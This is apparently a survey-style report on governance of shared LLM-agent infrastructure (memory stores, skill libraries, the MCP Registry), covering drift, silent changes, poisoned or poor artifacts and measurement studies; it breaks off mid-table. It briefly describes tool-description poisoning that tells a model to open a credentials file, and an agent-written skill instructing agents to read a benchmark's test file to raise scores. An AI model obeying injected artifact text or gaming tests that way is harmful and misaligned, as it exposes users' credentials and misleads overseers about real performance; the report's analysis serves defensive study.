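# Governance problems of shared infrastructure for LLM agents: drift, malicious artifacts, and the timing of standards

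## What LLM agents share, and three ways it can fail

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. The programmer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an LLM agent as a system that uses such a model and "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Ordinary software sends the model the goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command that edits files. The model's output names a tool and the inputs for it. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, until the model's output marks the task as done. An agent can therefore act directly on a flight-booking website. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with chatbots, which interact only with their users.

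This loop does not change the model. When a session ends, the text the model was working from is lost, so anything the agent will need again must be stored elsewhere. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, an April 2026 review by Zhou, Chai and colleagues, groups what is kept outside the model into memory, skills and protocols. Memory carries facts and past events from one session to the next, skills carry procedures, and protocols set the format an agent uses to communicate with tools and other agents. The review calls the software that hosts all three and runs the loop the "harness".

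Much of this equipment started out serving one agent at a time. It becomes shared infrastructure once many agents or organisations depend on the same memory store, skill library, registry or protocol. An artifact is any item that agents load from it: a skill, a tool server, a plugin, a memory entry. (Chan and colleagues use "agent infrastructure" for a different set of things, which takes in identity systems for agents and leaves memory out.)

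### Memory and skills

Shared memory consists of stored notes, facts or past task records that more than one agent or user can read or write. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, keeps both shared and private memory. Facts about a code repository are shared and, according to GitHub, available to every Copilot Memory user with access to that repository. A user's personal preferences are private and affect only that user's sessions.

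GitHub (2026) describes how agents record and share facts about a repository. An agent reviewing a proposed change notices that the same version number appears in three files and must match. It calls a storage tool to record this fact, the lines of code that support it and why it matters. When another agent starts work on that repository, the harness adds the most recent records to its prompt, with an instruction to check the cited lines before relying on a record.

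Agents can share information well beyond a single repository. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that several of a customer's agents can use at once, such as a read-only store for the whole organisation alongside writable stores for each user. Mozilla.ai went further with *cq*, a commons that agents consult before unfamiliar work. Its example of a useful entry is that a payment service returns a success code with an error message inside the response when requests are too frequent. When the hosted version, *cq exchange*, launched, any agent could query the public commons, but only Mozilla.ai could add to it because the review process for outside contributions was not yet finished.

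A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to carry out a type of task. In Agent Skills, an open format that Anthropic first developed, a skill is a folder with one required text file. The agent starts with only the name and description of each skill, reads the full instructions when a task matches, and then follows them, running any scripts in the folder. Because many products read the same format, a procedure one team wrote for itself can run unchanged in a stranger's agent.

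Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, formally define a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). C tests whether the skill applies to the current situation and goal, π is the policy that picks the next action, T tests whether to stop, and R is the interface (name, inputs, outputs) through which agents or other skills call the skill. A skill differs from a tool, which performs a single operation, and from a memory, which records what happened instead of how to act.

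Skills accumulate in libraries, which *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) defines as collections with some mechanism for finding or combining their contents. In many recent systems, the agents themselves add and edit entries. Li points out that an agent that edits such a library changes what future agents will read, so they receive its lessons as instructions.

### Protocols and registries

A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that programs exchange. The most widely used protocol for connecting agents to outside tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes three parts: a host, which is the application the user runs; clients inside the host; and servers, which each offer some capability. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents in this way. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan,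 2026) explains that the client copies the server's descriptions of its tools into the model's context and then executes the calls that the model selects. Installed server code runs with the user's credentials and access to files, so installing a stranger's server requires a good deal of trust. Other protocols, such as Agent2Agent (A2A), connect agents to one another.

A firm can run a protocol purely for its own agents, much as it runs an internal chat system. Chan and colleagues note that adoption is harder between organisations, because both sides have to use the same protocol.

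A registry is a public catalogue from which agents or their users install skills or tool servers. Model Context Protocol (2025) launched the official MCP Registry as a preview in September 2025. According to its documentation, each entry gives a server's name, where to find the program or remote service, and how to run it. The registry does not hold the code itself. Marketplaces copy these entries and may add ratings or checks. Publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, but the registry leaves security scanning to the marketplaces and the stores that hold the packages. A listing is therefore decent evidence of who published a server, but very little evidence that it is safe.

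### The three problems

In Section 8.5 of their review, on the move from private to shared infrastructure, Zhou and colleagues write that drift, malicious or low-quality artifacts, and standards that arrive too early or too late can each destabilise the ecosystem. They conclude that version control, permission auditing, provenance and rollback are now part of the institutional design of such systems, and no longer only an engineering matter for each harness. They support the sentence on the problems with two citations, one of them from 2010, and no data, so it works best as a list of things to look for.

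"Drift" covers at least three different events, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

*Environment drift* happens when an artifact stays the same while the services, packages or interfaces it relies on change. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists eight varieties, including moved web addresses, renamed data fields and new login methods. Much outside change is harmless. An old version number in a comment breaks nothing, but in an install instruction it can stop the whole procedure. In Jiang and colleagues' terms, the procedure (π) no longer works but the applicability check (C) still returns "applies", so agents keep choosing the skill.

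*Silent change* is close to the reverse. The artifact changes in content or destination, but its name stays the same and nobody tells the users. For example, the owner of a tool server can point a registered name at a different host. Kraishan found silent changes in about two fifths of the registry's servers with more than one published version. That figure covers only what servers advertise. The registry does not record tool definitions, so it does not show changes in what a tool does.

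In *library decay*, a collection gets worse as its own additions and edits pile up, even if nothing outside it changes. *SKILL-KD* (2026) traces edits to one rule for reading numbers out of documents. One edit had the agent keep units, a later one had it drop units already present in the question, and another changed which units to keep when the number was a currency amount. Each edit responded to a real case, but the rule never stabilized. In a simulation of unmanaged growth, *SkillOps* (2026) found that searches increasingly returned redundant copies, broken checks and skills whose inputs did not fit the task.

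Version pinning, which fixes an installation to one exact version, works well against silent changes to downloaded files, especially if the client also checks a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the content). It cannot prevent changes on a remote server. It may do harm when there is environment drift, since a pinned skill stays broken after its author has repaired it. Environment drift requires regular testing against the live services. Library decay needs an editor, human or automated, who merges, tests and deletes.

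The second problem, malicious or poor-quality artifacts, includes both deliberate attacks and honest mistakes. Poisoning means deliberately placing content in shared infrastructure so that agents which load it misbehave. It works because the model receives an artifact's text alongside its legitimate instructions, so a line in a tool description can instruct it to open a file of credentials before doing anything else. An honest author's mistake reaches the model in the same way. GitHub grouped outdated, incorrect and maliciously injected memories together as its biggest concern about shared memory. They require different defenses, however, because scanning for hostile code or checking the publisher's identity won't catch bad advice given in good faith.

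The third problem is timing. A standard set too early fixes a common design before its designers know enough about what it must do, while one set too late arrives after incompatible or insecure practices have become hard to replace. Either can end in lock-in, where a design persists because each user would lose by switching alone, even if all would gain by switching together. The MCP Registry is a small example of this difficulty. Its maintainers kept the design open by calling it a preview and warning of breaking changes. But by August 2026 it listed 21,643 servers in a format with no place for tool definitions, and adding one now would mean asking thousands of publishers to fill it.

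### Four tools of governance

Version control keeps and labels each version of an artifact, so users can see what changed and pin the version they tested. Permission auditing checks and records what each agent or artifact may read, write or run. Provenance is a verifiable record of who made an artifact, from what sources, and how it has changed. Rollback returns a store or an installation to an earlier state.

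Chan and colleagues use "rollback" differently, to mean undoing an agent's actions. Restoring yesterday's memory store does not reverse a payment that an agent made because of a bad entry. It also does not remove copies of that entry elsewhere. That requires a recall, which removes or disables a bad artifact everywhere that agents have installed or copied it.

Much of this already exists within individual organisations. Anthropic's memory stores offer scoped permissions, a log of the agent and session that produced each entry, and a way to restore earlier versions. But when a thousand firms have copied a skill, nobody owns it in the way an organisation owns its memory store.

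### How an error circulates

Zhou and colleagues also explain in their review how a fault can spread between modules. A harness can distil repeated task records into a new skill, and every run of a skill adds records to memory, which is how such systems improve with practice. But a poisoned memory entry can also lead to a flawed skill, whose task records then contaminate memory again. They argue that quality control inside any one module cannot break this cycle. They base this argument on the systems' architecture and do not report an observed case.

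Suppose an accountant publishes a skill for matching a firm's invoices against incoming payments, and several hundred firms install it. An agent using the skill requests the month's payments from a payment company's interface and marks every invoice without a match as unpaid. Later, the payment company starts returning at most 100 payments per request, and agents must make further requests to get the rest. The skill's instructions call for only one request, so agents at firms with more than 100 payments a month start to report paid invoices as unpaid, while firms with fewer payments notice nothing.

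At one larger firm, a dozen agents share a memory store. One looks into three false reports, finds that the customers had paid, and writes a note saying that the payment list is incomplete, so unmatched invoices from regular customers should be treated as paid. The note is right about those three invoices. The other agents read it in their next sessions and follow it. The complaints stop, but regular customers who have not paid no longer get reminders. If the harness also turns frequent notes into skills, the workaround becomes part of the firm's copy of the procedure, and each clean report goes into memory as another success.

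No one in this story has enough information to recognize the failure. The author has an unchanged file and perhaps a stray complaint. The payment company receives valid requests and answers them correctly. The registry lists the same version as before. One user saw a problem that went away, and the users of the other eleven agents may never have seen it. To connect the interface change with the missing reminders, someone would need the payment company's change log, the text of the skill and the history of the memory store, plus records from other firms to show that the fault was general. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a partial answer, a scheduled process called "dreaming" that reviews sessions and memory stores for patterns a single agent cannot see. Here, it would have access to only one firm's records.

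Repair is also awkward. When the author adds the further requests, firms that pinned the old version do not get them, and agents with the note keep following it. GitHub's check of cited code would probably miss the problem, because the relevant fact lies in another company's interface and nothing in the firm's own files contradicts the note. Someone could use provenance records to trace the note to the agent that wrote it, once they had a reason to look. Deleting the note before the corrected skill arrives brings the false reports back.

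### What each kind of evidence can show

Registry measurements count how often public entries change, move or vanish. They can cover a whole population of entries, but a changed description does not necessarily break a task. Controlled experiments measure the effect on tasks by running agents with and without a stale skill or a planted memory, in conditions the researchers choose. *SkillOps*, for example, raised the density of degradation in its library from 15% to 90% as a stress test, so those figures do not estimate degradation in ordinary libraries.

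Security scans estimate how many artifacts look dangerous, but their raw counts need correcting for false positives. Kraishan checked 294 of a scanner's findings by hand and judged 56% of them real. Incident reports can establish that an attack happened and how it worked, but not how often attacks happen, because victims and security firms decide what to publish. Trials of safeguards measure protection directly, but the safeguard's builder often runs them. GitHub planted false memories in its own system and reported that agents caught the contradictions in all test cases, though an attacker who had studied the check might get past it.

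Researchers can hardly run experiments on the timing of standards. They can use economic theory to identify the conditions under which users get stuck with a poor design, and the history of older technologies to check whether that has happened. The record of agent protocols since 2024 includes dates, revisions and reversals, but it covers only one sequence of events, so researchers can't observe what would have happened if the same protocol had come out a year later.

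## Registry records: how often shared tools change or disappear

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry keeps a version history for every server it lists. Publishers cannot edit a version's record after publication, so they must submit a new record with a new version number to change an entry. The old records stay, so researchers can compare each one with the next.

However, the records limit a server's description to 100 characters and have no field for tool definitions, meaning the names, descriptions and accepted inputs of the server's tools. Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the 72,606 version records that the registry held in August 2026. The publisher of a remote server could therefore leave the registry entry unchanged while replacing a tool that reads files with one that deletes them. Model Context Protocol's charter for the registry includes "capabilities"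 in the scope of the record format, so later versions may add some of the missing information.

### What changed between versions

Kraishan's census covered 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had more than one published version. Kraishan compared each version of those 8,900 with the one before it (37,160 pairs), checking for changes to the description, packages and remote addresses. At least one of these had changed in 51.1% of these servers, and 40.6% had silent changes.

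| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description reworded | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

The 40.6% figure counts any rewording of a server's description as a silent change, so a corrected typo counts the same as a new purpose. About nine in ten of the servers in the 40.6% had reworded their descriptions. The figure also excludes servers with a single version, which have had no chance to change. Across the whole registry, about 17% of servers had changed silently and under 2% had moved to a different host.

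The 370 moves to a different host are the most worrying item in the table, because the protocol does not notify clients that installed the server earlier. Kraishan thinks most of the moves are routine, such as a publisher switching hosting companies, but a takeover by an attacker would produce the same record.

Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan takes this to mean that a review at installation often describes a server that has already changed. It may equally reflect publishers fixing mistakes in new listings within the hour, before anyone has installed the server.

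### Silent change as a warning sign

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for 31 patterns of risky code. The scan flagged 11.1% of them for at least one high-severity problem, usually because the server accepted network connections without checking who was connecting. Correcting for false alarms lowers the estimate to about 7.6%. The scan found no openly poisoned tool descriptions, but a pattern search would miss disguised instructions.

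Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, so this does not mean "three times as likely". For example, if 10% of servers without silent changes had such a finding (odds of 1 to 9), the share among servers with silent changes would be about 25%, or 2.5 times as high.

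This comparison does not show that silent changes cause security problems. Kraishan measured both at one point in time and suggests that each is a symptom of careless development. Project size could also explain the link. A larger code base gives the scanner more text to match, and in a separate model Kraishan found that the odds of a high-severity finding rose steeply with the number of files. Larger projects probably also publish more versions, and each new version could introduce a silent change. The 2.96 figure does not adjust for any of these factors.

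The scanner's errors make the link between its flags and silent change further uncertain. Overall, 56% of the flags inspected were judged correct, but the share varied by type: 93% for dependencies without a fixed version, 71% for missing authentication and 17% for command injection. One person made all the judgements, so it is unknown how often a second rater would have disagreed. False alarms would make the link look weaker than it is if they were spread evenly across servers, but stronger if they were concentrated in large projects.

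The link could still prompt closer inspection. Anyone can check the registry for silent changes with almost no effort, whereas Kraishan could not fetch source code for a third of the servers.

### Why checking the busiest entries is not enough

The census totals changes over the registry's first eleven months but does not follow a fixed group of servers. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed a fixed group through 120 snapshots of the same registry, taken between 30 April and 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers in those 89 days. Bharti hashed each server's whole entry and its description separately in every snapshot, so that any edit produced a new hash.

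Three quarters of the servers (75.2%) never changed, and the 5% that changed most accounted for 61% of all changes. Kraishan's figure for servers that changed is much higher, at 51.1%, mostly because it leaves out servers with only one version. With those included, it falls to 21%.

Daily rates are a poor guide to how fast the registry as a whole goes out of date, because the same servers keep changing. On a median day, 1.465% of entries changed. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, the share with at least one change after 30 days would be 1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰, or 35.8%. Bharti followed groups of servers for 30 days and found that 11.9% had changed at least once, and that 3.3% had a changed description.

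Bharti focuses mainly on services that screen registry descriptions for signs of danger and publish a verdict on each server. A verdict may stop applying once the description changes. Bharti tested whether these services could save effort by re-checking only the servers that had changed most often, ranking servers on their changes over the first 44 or 60 days and then seeing which ones changed afterwards. Re-checking the top 5% caught only about a fifth of the already listed servers whose descriptions later changed, and roughly a tenth of all servers whose descriptions changed.

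The method fails even though past changes do predict future ones. Of the servers whose descriptions were rewritten in the first half of the period, 13.8% had them rewritten again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the others. But only 613 of 12,193 servers had a rewritten description in the first 44 days, so the ranking has no basis for ordering the rest. About half of the later changes were at servers that joined after Bharti had drawn up the ranking. Servers also change most often when they are new. In a group that Bharti followed throughout, changes of any kind fell from 20.2 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

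Bharti recommends storing a hash of the description with each verdict and re-checking whenever the hash changes, which would have meant about 39 checks a day in July. A regular sweep of the whole registry would catch anything this missed. At July's size, a weekly sweep would have covered about 2,700 entries a day. By October the registry had more than doubled, to 49,562 records (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*), so a weekly sweep would now cover about 7,000 a day.

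Bharti runs a commercial scanning service and so has an interest in the subject, but the recommendation rests on data that Bharti has released, except for publishers' names. The service's results are not public, but they are unflattering to it. Of 18,543 verdicts in force, 747 referred to text that was no longer in the registry. In about half of those cases, the text was already gone when the scanner judged it, because the scanner was using an old copy.

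None of this is direct evidence about tool poisoning. Bharti also warns against treating the stable three quarters as safe, because the tools behind an unchanged description may still change.

### Servers that no longer work

Entries almost never leave the registry. Only 133 of the servers in Bharti's snapshots were missing at the end. The Model Context Protocol's *moderation policy* allows the removal of malware, spam and non-functioning servers, but not of servers that are merely buggy or have security vulnerabilities. Even a removed entry remains readable, with its status set to "deleted". Many listed servers may therefore not run.

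The earliest large count comes from Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*. In late summer 2025 they collected 16,950 server listings from six marketplaces and kept 8,060 as valid. The rest were mostly placeholders with no real code, copies that nobody had developed further, and abandoned projects. In a sample of 500 entries checked by hand, their automatic filter had correctly classified 93.5% of the invalid ones.

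They also report that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for more than a year. That figure is hard to accept because Anthropic had released MCP less than ten months before the collection ended, so no server written for it could have been idle that long. Their filter was also supposed to exclude projects without a change in twelve months. The finding that 40.9% had received an update in the previous 90 days does not have this problem.

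A year later, Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to run the servers instead of reading their repositories. Afsar drew a random sample of 400 from the official registry's 7,258 active servers that users install from npm, a public store of JavaScript packages, and run on their own machines. Afsar tried each server once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Of the 400, 48.8% started, 37.5% failed to start, and 13.3% needed credentials. Two thirds of the servers on a hand-picked list of 24 well-known ones started, which suggests that studies of popular servers make the registry look more reliable than it is.

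One attempt can miss a server that had a temporary fault, so the share of working servers is at least 48.8%. The test also cannot separate servers that stopped working from those that never worked. Afsar, like Guo and colleagues, found about half of the entries usable, but the two studies used different catalogues and tests, so their similar results do not show that the share has stayed constant.

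Remote servers can disappear without any change to a package. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,869 remote servers on the Smithery marketplace every week for three months. The share that responded properly fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. The researchers attribute the decline to updates that made servers incompatible with the software around them, because the most common errors were "bad request" and "internal server error". That may be right, but a server also returns "bad request" when the caller omits a required setting.

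The decline was slower in the official registry. In a study mainly about the uptake of a protocol revision, Wang and colleagues contacted 1,000 randomly chosen remote servers on 24 October 2026 and again on 24 November. The number they could not reach rose from 40 to 119. A single host with a faulty encrypted connection accounted for 47 of the failures and may well have recovered since. The registry still listed the same address for 984 of the 1,000 servers, so a user reading it would have seen almost no sign of trouble.

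At the other extreme, *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 193 of 464 servers (41.6%) were unreachable about three days after answering. The study found its servers by scanning the internet, which also picks up short-lived test deployments that their owners may never have meant to share. Its rate is therefore weak evidence of how often servers that someone chose to list become unreachable.

### How agents cope with changed tools

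Liu and colleagues also installed old versions of servers and retrieved each version's tool list. They managed this for 9,273 versions of 515 servers from npm, a sample separate from the Smithery servers. Of the tools in a server's first version, publishers had modified 32.5% and withdrawn 22.1% by the latest version, a total of 54.6%. New tools and reworded tool descriptions were the most common kinds of change. The sample excludes servers that would not run, so it probably overrepresents projects with active maintainers.

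To test how such changes affect agents, they wrote 201 multi-tool tasks for 123 servers. A language model then edited the servers' code for up to five rounds, imitating changes from the real version histories while keeping existing functions intact. Twelve models attempted the tasks with the original tools, then with the tools as they stood after three and five rounds of edits. Another model graded the results from 1 to 10.

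After the tools changed, GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18, drops of about 14%. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by only about 5%, and a few weaker models scored slightly higher. Mistakes in planning and in interpreting tool output each rose by about a third, while malformed calls and wrong tool choices did not rise significantly. Adding tools and rewording descriptions hurt performance most, while removing tools made little difference.

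In one example, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tools, it searched by city and found every train. After an edit, the ticket tool's description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched between only two stations, and missed the trains between other stations, even though searching by city still worked. Its score dropped from 10 to 5. A developer reviewing the edit would most likely have approved it as better documentation.

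The drop in scores shows that the servers became harder to use as they accumulated tools and text. Liu and colleagues describe it as a failure to adapt, but their design does not quite test that. Each run began with an empty history and the current tool descriptions, so the agents had no experience with earlier versions to adapt from. An agent following a skill written for the original tools might do even worse.

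Their check on real version histories has a similar weakness. On 86 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with current versions of the servers and 6.63 with older ones. They read this as confirming the main result, even though the newer tools gave the better score. A likely explanation for the gap is that the tasks, written for the current tools, sometimes asked for things the older ones could not do.

### Telling maintenance from harm

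Most changes to tools are probably routine upkeep, but a few give an agent powers that nobody approved. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) tried to separate the two by comparing tool definitions across 604 releases of 39 servers. Of the 2,004 changed definitions, 807 differed only in the description or title. The other 1,197 changed the accepted inputs, and 580 of these still accepted every call that the previous release had accepted. Developers call such updates backward compatible and usually regard them as safe.

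But 412 of those 580 updates also allowed something new, and by the researchers' own labelling, at least 76 of them let the agent choose what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. For example, the Desktop Commander server has a tool that runs commands on the user's computer, and an update added an input for choosing the command interpreter. Every old call still worked, but a safety rule written for one interpreter no longer covered everything the tool could run. The 76 cases come from a handful of servers in a non-random sample, so they show that such updates happen but not how often.

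Users are unlikely to hear about these changes. Ameur and colleagues examined eight products, including chat applications, programming kits and a scanner. They could determine how six of the products handled a tool whose inputs had widened, and none of the six asked the user to approve the tool again.

Comparing definitions also has limits, because the same call can have different effects in different versions. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, tested this on real releases. When an agent asks GitHub's tool server to create a repository and supplies only a name, version 1.3 requests a public repository and version 1.4 a private one. The tool's definition changed along with the default, so a careful comparison would catch this. A comparison would have missed the change in DBHub, a server that gives agents access to databases. Version 0.22.2 altered a database that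 was supposed to be read-only, and version 0.22.6 refused the identical call, with no relevant difference in the tool's definition. Behaviour can also change while the version stays the same (*ProbeID*, 2026).

Both updates made the server safer, and the risk came from undoing them. In Kim and Kang's tests, an agent prepared a call using version 1.4 of GitHub's server, the operator rolled back to version 1.3 before the call ran, and the request for a private repository became a request for a public one. Someone has to run the tool and look at the result to notice a difference like this. A registry would show at most a new version number for DBHub's repair, just as it would for a release that introduced the fault.

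## Experiments on skill libraries that go stale or fill with poor entries

Researchers have measured how well agents work with outdated or poorly maintained skills. Some experiments test environment drift. Others test library decay by letting an agent build its own skill library and tracking whether its results improve. In both kinds of experiment, the poor entries are accidental rather than malicious.

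### Checking only what a skill relies on

The simplest way to look for environment drift is to check every web address, version number and setting that a skill mentions. This raises many false alarms, because skills mention many things they do not rely on. SkillGuard, a tool built by Fan and colleagues, first identifies which of these the skill relies on, then checks only those.

Suppose a skill for producing sales reports contains the number 2.1 twice. A comment at the top notes that version 2.1 of a charting package was current when the author wrote the skill. Further down, a command installs version 2.1 of that package. The package's maintainers then withdraw 2.1 and publish 2.2 in its place. SkillGuard would handle this as follows:

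1. It searches the text for 15 families of patterns, such as web addresses, version numbers and environment variables. A language model adds assumptions that have no fixed pattern, such as the expected format of a response. Both mentions of 2.1 go on the list.
2. The language model marks each item as operational if the skill needs it to work correctly, and as incidental if not. The install command is operational and the comment is incidental.
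3. SkillGuard drops the incidental items and compares the rest with a list of known changes, or with live sources such as package stores. It reports the install command.
4. A language model receives the skill, the failed assumption, the line it came from, and the old and new values. It writes two corrected versions, and SkillGuard keeps the first one that passes a check of the text.

A tool that checked every mention would have sent two alerts here, one of them useless.

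Fan and colleagues built DriftBench, a set of 880 test pairs, to measure the difference. In 281 of them, something the skill relies on has changed. A language model proposed 174 of these changes, and the other 107 come from real change logs and package stores. The remaining 599 pairs are controls in which the skill is still valid. Of these, 49 have no change, 300 change only the formatting, and 250 change a value the skill does not rely on.

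SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 controls, so its true false-alarm rate on cases like these is probably below 0.6%. Fan and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 40% for plain probes, which check every mention. The probes found 30% of the real changes. At those rates, only about a quarter of their alerts on the full benchmark would be correct, but the paper reports 60%, so the probes must have been tested on a different set of cases, whose size the paper does not give. The advantage of sorting mentions first is believable, but its size is uncertain.

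SkillGuard also misses many known changes, finding 76% with the strongest of five language models and 24% with the weakest. The breakdown for the strongest model covers only 42 changes. SkillGuard found 32 of them and repaired 25, so about 60% of the outdated skills received an accepted repair.

Whether a repair succeeded depended mostly on whether the model was told what had changed. When told only that a skill was stale, the model fixed 2 of 20 skills in one round (10%), compared with 25 of 32 (78%) when SkillGuard told it which assumption had failed. But a plain description of the change led to 12 of 20 fixes (60%), and the difference between that and SkillGuard's result could easily be chance (p = 0.21). All three attempts to repair login methods failed, probably because a new login method needs a new procedure and not just a new value.

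In these figures, a skill counts as fixed if the new value appears in its text and the old one is gone. The check does not run the skill, so a repaired skill could install version 2.2 and then fail because the same release renamed a function. The check can also reject good repairs. In the example above, a repair that corrected the command but left the comment alone would fail the check, because 2.1 would still appear in the text.

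Fan and colleagues also tried SkillGuard on 49 real skills, using live sources. By labels they had fixed beforehand, 22 of the skills had drifted. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly, and missed 10. The standard for drift was broad. Reviewers later decided that one of the two apparent false alarms, a documentation page that had moved to a new address, was genuine drift, although the paper argues that such moves may be harmless. Some of the 22 skills may therefore still have worked.

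### Skills that become wrong without an error

SkillGuard works best on values it can look up. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which a skill explains how to use a software project and the project then publishes a new release. In one example, version 2.3.0 of Flask, a Python framework for web applications, removed a setting called FLASK_ENV, which described the environment an application was running in. A skill written for version 2.2.5 has a script that sets FLASK_ENV. That line still runs, because setting an environment variable does not cause an error, but it no longer has any effect. Other lines in the skill read a property that the release removed, and those should raise errors.

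An agent that relies on a skill may have little chance to notice such a mismatch. In a side test on ten projects, GPT-5.4 scored 5.88 out of 10 with no help, 8.68 with up-to-date skills and 8.64 with the projects' source code. The skills used about a fifth as many tokens (units of text) as the source code, but an agent that skips the source to save money also skips the one place where it could see that the skill is wrong.

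The main experiment tested whether agents could update skills when they had the official record of every change. It covered 105 releases of 57 projects. For each release, the researchers marked the lines of the old skills that the release had made wrong, a median of 92 lines per release. The score, F1, combines the share of stale lines that the agent changed (recall) with the share of its changes that fell on stale lines (precision).

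Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the six models, at 69.7%, and MiniMax M2.5 scored lowest, at 29.9%. MiniMax M2.5 changed only 22.6% of the stale lines, while GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of them, but on average 44% of the lines GPT-5.4 changed were not marked as stale. On 20 of the hardest releases, telling the agents which files needed attention raised the average score only from 32.8% to 45.0%, so most of the difficulty was not in finding the right files.

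Duan and colleagues chose releases that had made some skills wrong, so their results do not show how often this happens. They did not test the updated skills on real tasks, and their score penalises harmless rewording. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. But these agents had a complete list of changes, whereas the author of a public skill may not know that a new release exists.

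### What happens when agents write their own skills

Library decay starts with the entries that agents add, and skills that models write for themselves have not helped much on average. Jiang and colleagues report that on SkillsBench, a benchmark that compares agents with and without skills, self-written skills lowered success by 1.3 percentage points on average and helped in only one of five configurations. *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites the same benchmark for a change of 0.0 points from self-written skills and a gain of 16.2 points from skills curated by people. The two figures for self-written skills differ, but neither shows an average benefit.

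Jiang and colleagues contrast this with Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, which ran each new skill in the game and stored only those that worked. In SkillsBench, models wrote skills without repeatedly testing and correcting them.

*SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let agents learn from results. The benchmark, released in April 2026, has 166 office and data tasks in 20 families of eight or nine. The tasks in a family share a workflow but differ in subject and difficulty. An agent starts each family with no skills. After each task it receives feedback on what was missing or wrong, and it may add, revise or delete skills before the next one. The table shows six of the 11 models.

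| Model | Success without skills | Success with its own skills | Skills written per family | Tasks that used a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7% | 71.1% | 1.05 | 46% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.3% | 34.9% | 2.50 | 33% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.4% | 56.0% | 1.50 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.6% | 56.6% | 2.55 | 53% |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 45.2% | 44.6% | 5.45 | 12% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 52.4% | 46.4% | 1.10 | 85% |

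Five of the 11 models solved 4 to 14 more tasks with their own skills. Another five changed by at most one task, a difference too small to mean much. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 10 fewer.

Zhao and colleagues found that once an agent had saved a wrong skill, later tasks in the same family often repeated the mistake. They did not plant wrong skills, so the experiment does not measure how much damage one causes. The Qwen models and some of the MiniMax models wrote a new skill after almost every task and ended up with many overlapping entries. Zhao and colleagues conclude that nearly every model can write skills, and that the important difference is whether it can recognise and repair a bad one.

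A small library does not guarantee success, however. GPT-5.3 Codex kept about one skill per family and used it on 85% of tasks, but its performance got worse. If that skill is wrong, frequent use repeats the error across many tasks.

One published edit shows both the promise of this kind of learning and a problem with measuring it. An agent had filled in a spreadsheet with formulas, but its software did not calculate their results, so a program reading the values found nothing. The revised skill explains how to store the calculated values as well, which would be useful in any office. It also tells agents to start by finding and reading the file that contains the benchmark's tests, which may well raise scores but would not help with ordinary spreadsheets, because they have no test file.

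It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from having a library. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law and finance, ordered roughly from easy to hard. Agents that worked through the tasks in order, with feedback and a growing skill library, did better than agents that started afresh on each task in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field. But in tests of two models in three fields, agents that kept their earlier work and feedback in context and wrote no skills scored almost the same on average as agents with a skill library (0.569 and 0.568). Skills helped more with repeatable procedures and strict output formats, while keeping earlier work and feedback in context was often better for open-ended questions.

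In SKILLFLOW, by contrast, giving Claude Opus 4.6 its full history instead of skills lowered its success rate to about 50%, well below its score with no help. The tasks and the form of the history differed, so both results can be right. Neither experiment measured the benefit of letting other agents use a library. That benefit depends on the quality of the entries, and Guan and colleagues agree with Zhao and colleagues about weaker models: GPT-4o stored more skills than the stronger models and reused them less often.

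### Too many skills, or too many bad ones?

A growing library could harm an agent because of its size alone, or because a larger share of its entries is bad. Li reports from a survey of the field that simple searches can start to return worse results once a library holds between tens and hundreds of skills. *SkillOps* comes closest to separating the effect of size from the effect of bad entries. Its experiments used plans for household tasks in a text-based simulation and counted a plan as correct only if it exactly matched the reference plan.

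Song, Pu and Zhao, who built the *SkillOps* maintenance system, expanded a skill library from 200 to 2,000 entries in two ways. The share of degraded entries rose with size in one version and was meant to stay at half in the other. The table gives success rates at both sizes for three methods of choosing skills, none of which used SkillOps.

| How the agent chose skills | Degraded share rising | Degraded share meant to stay at half |
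|---|---|---|
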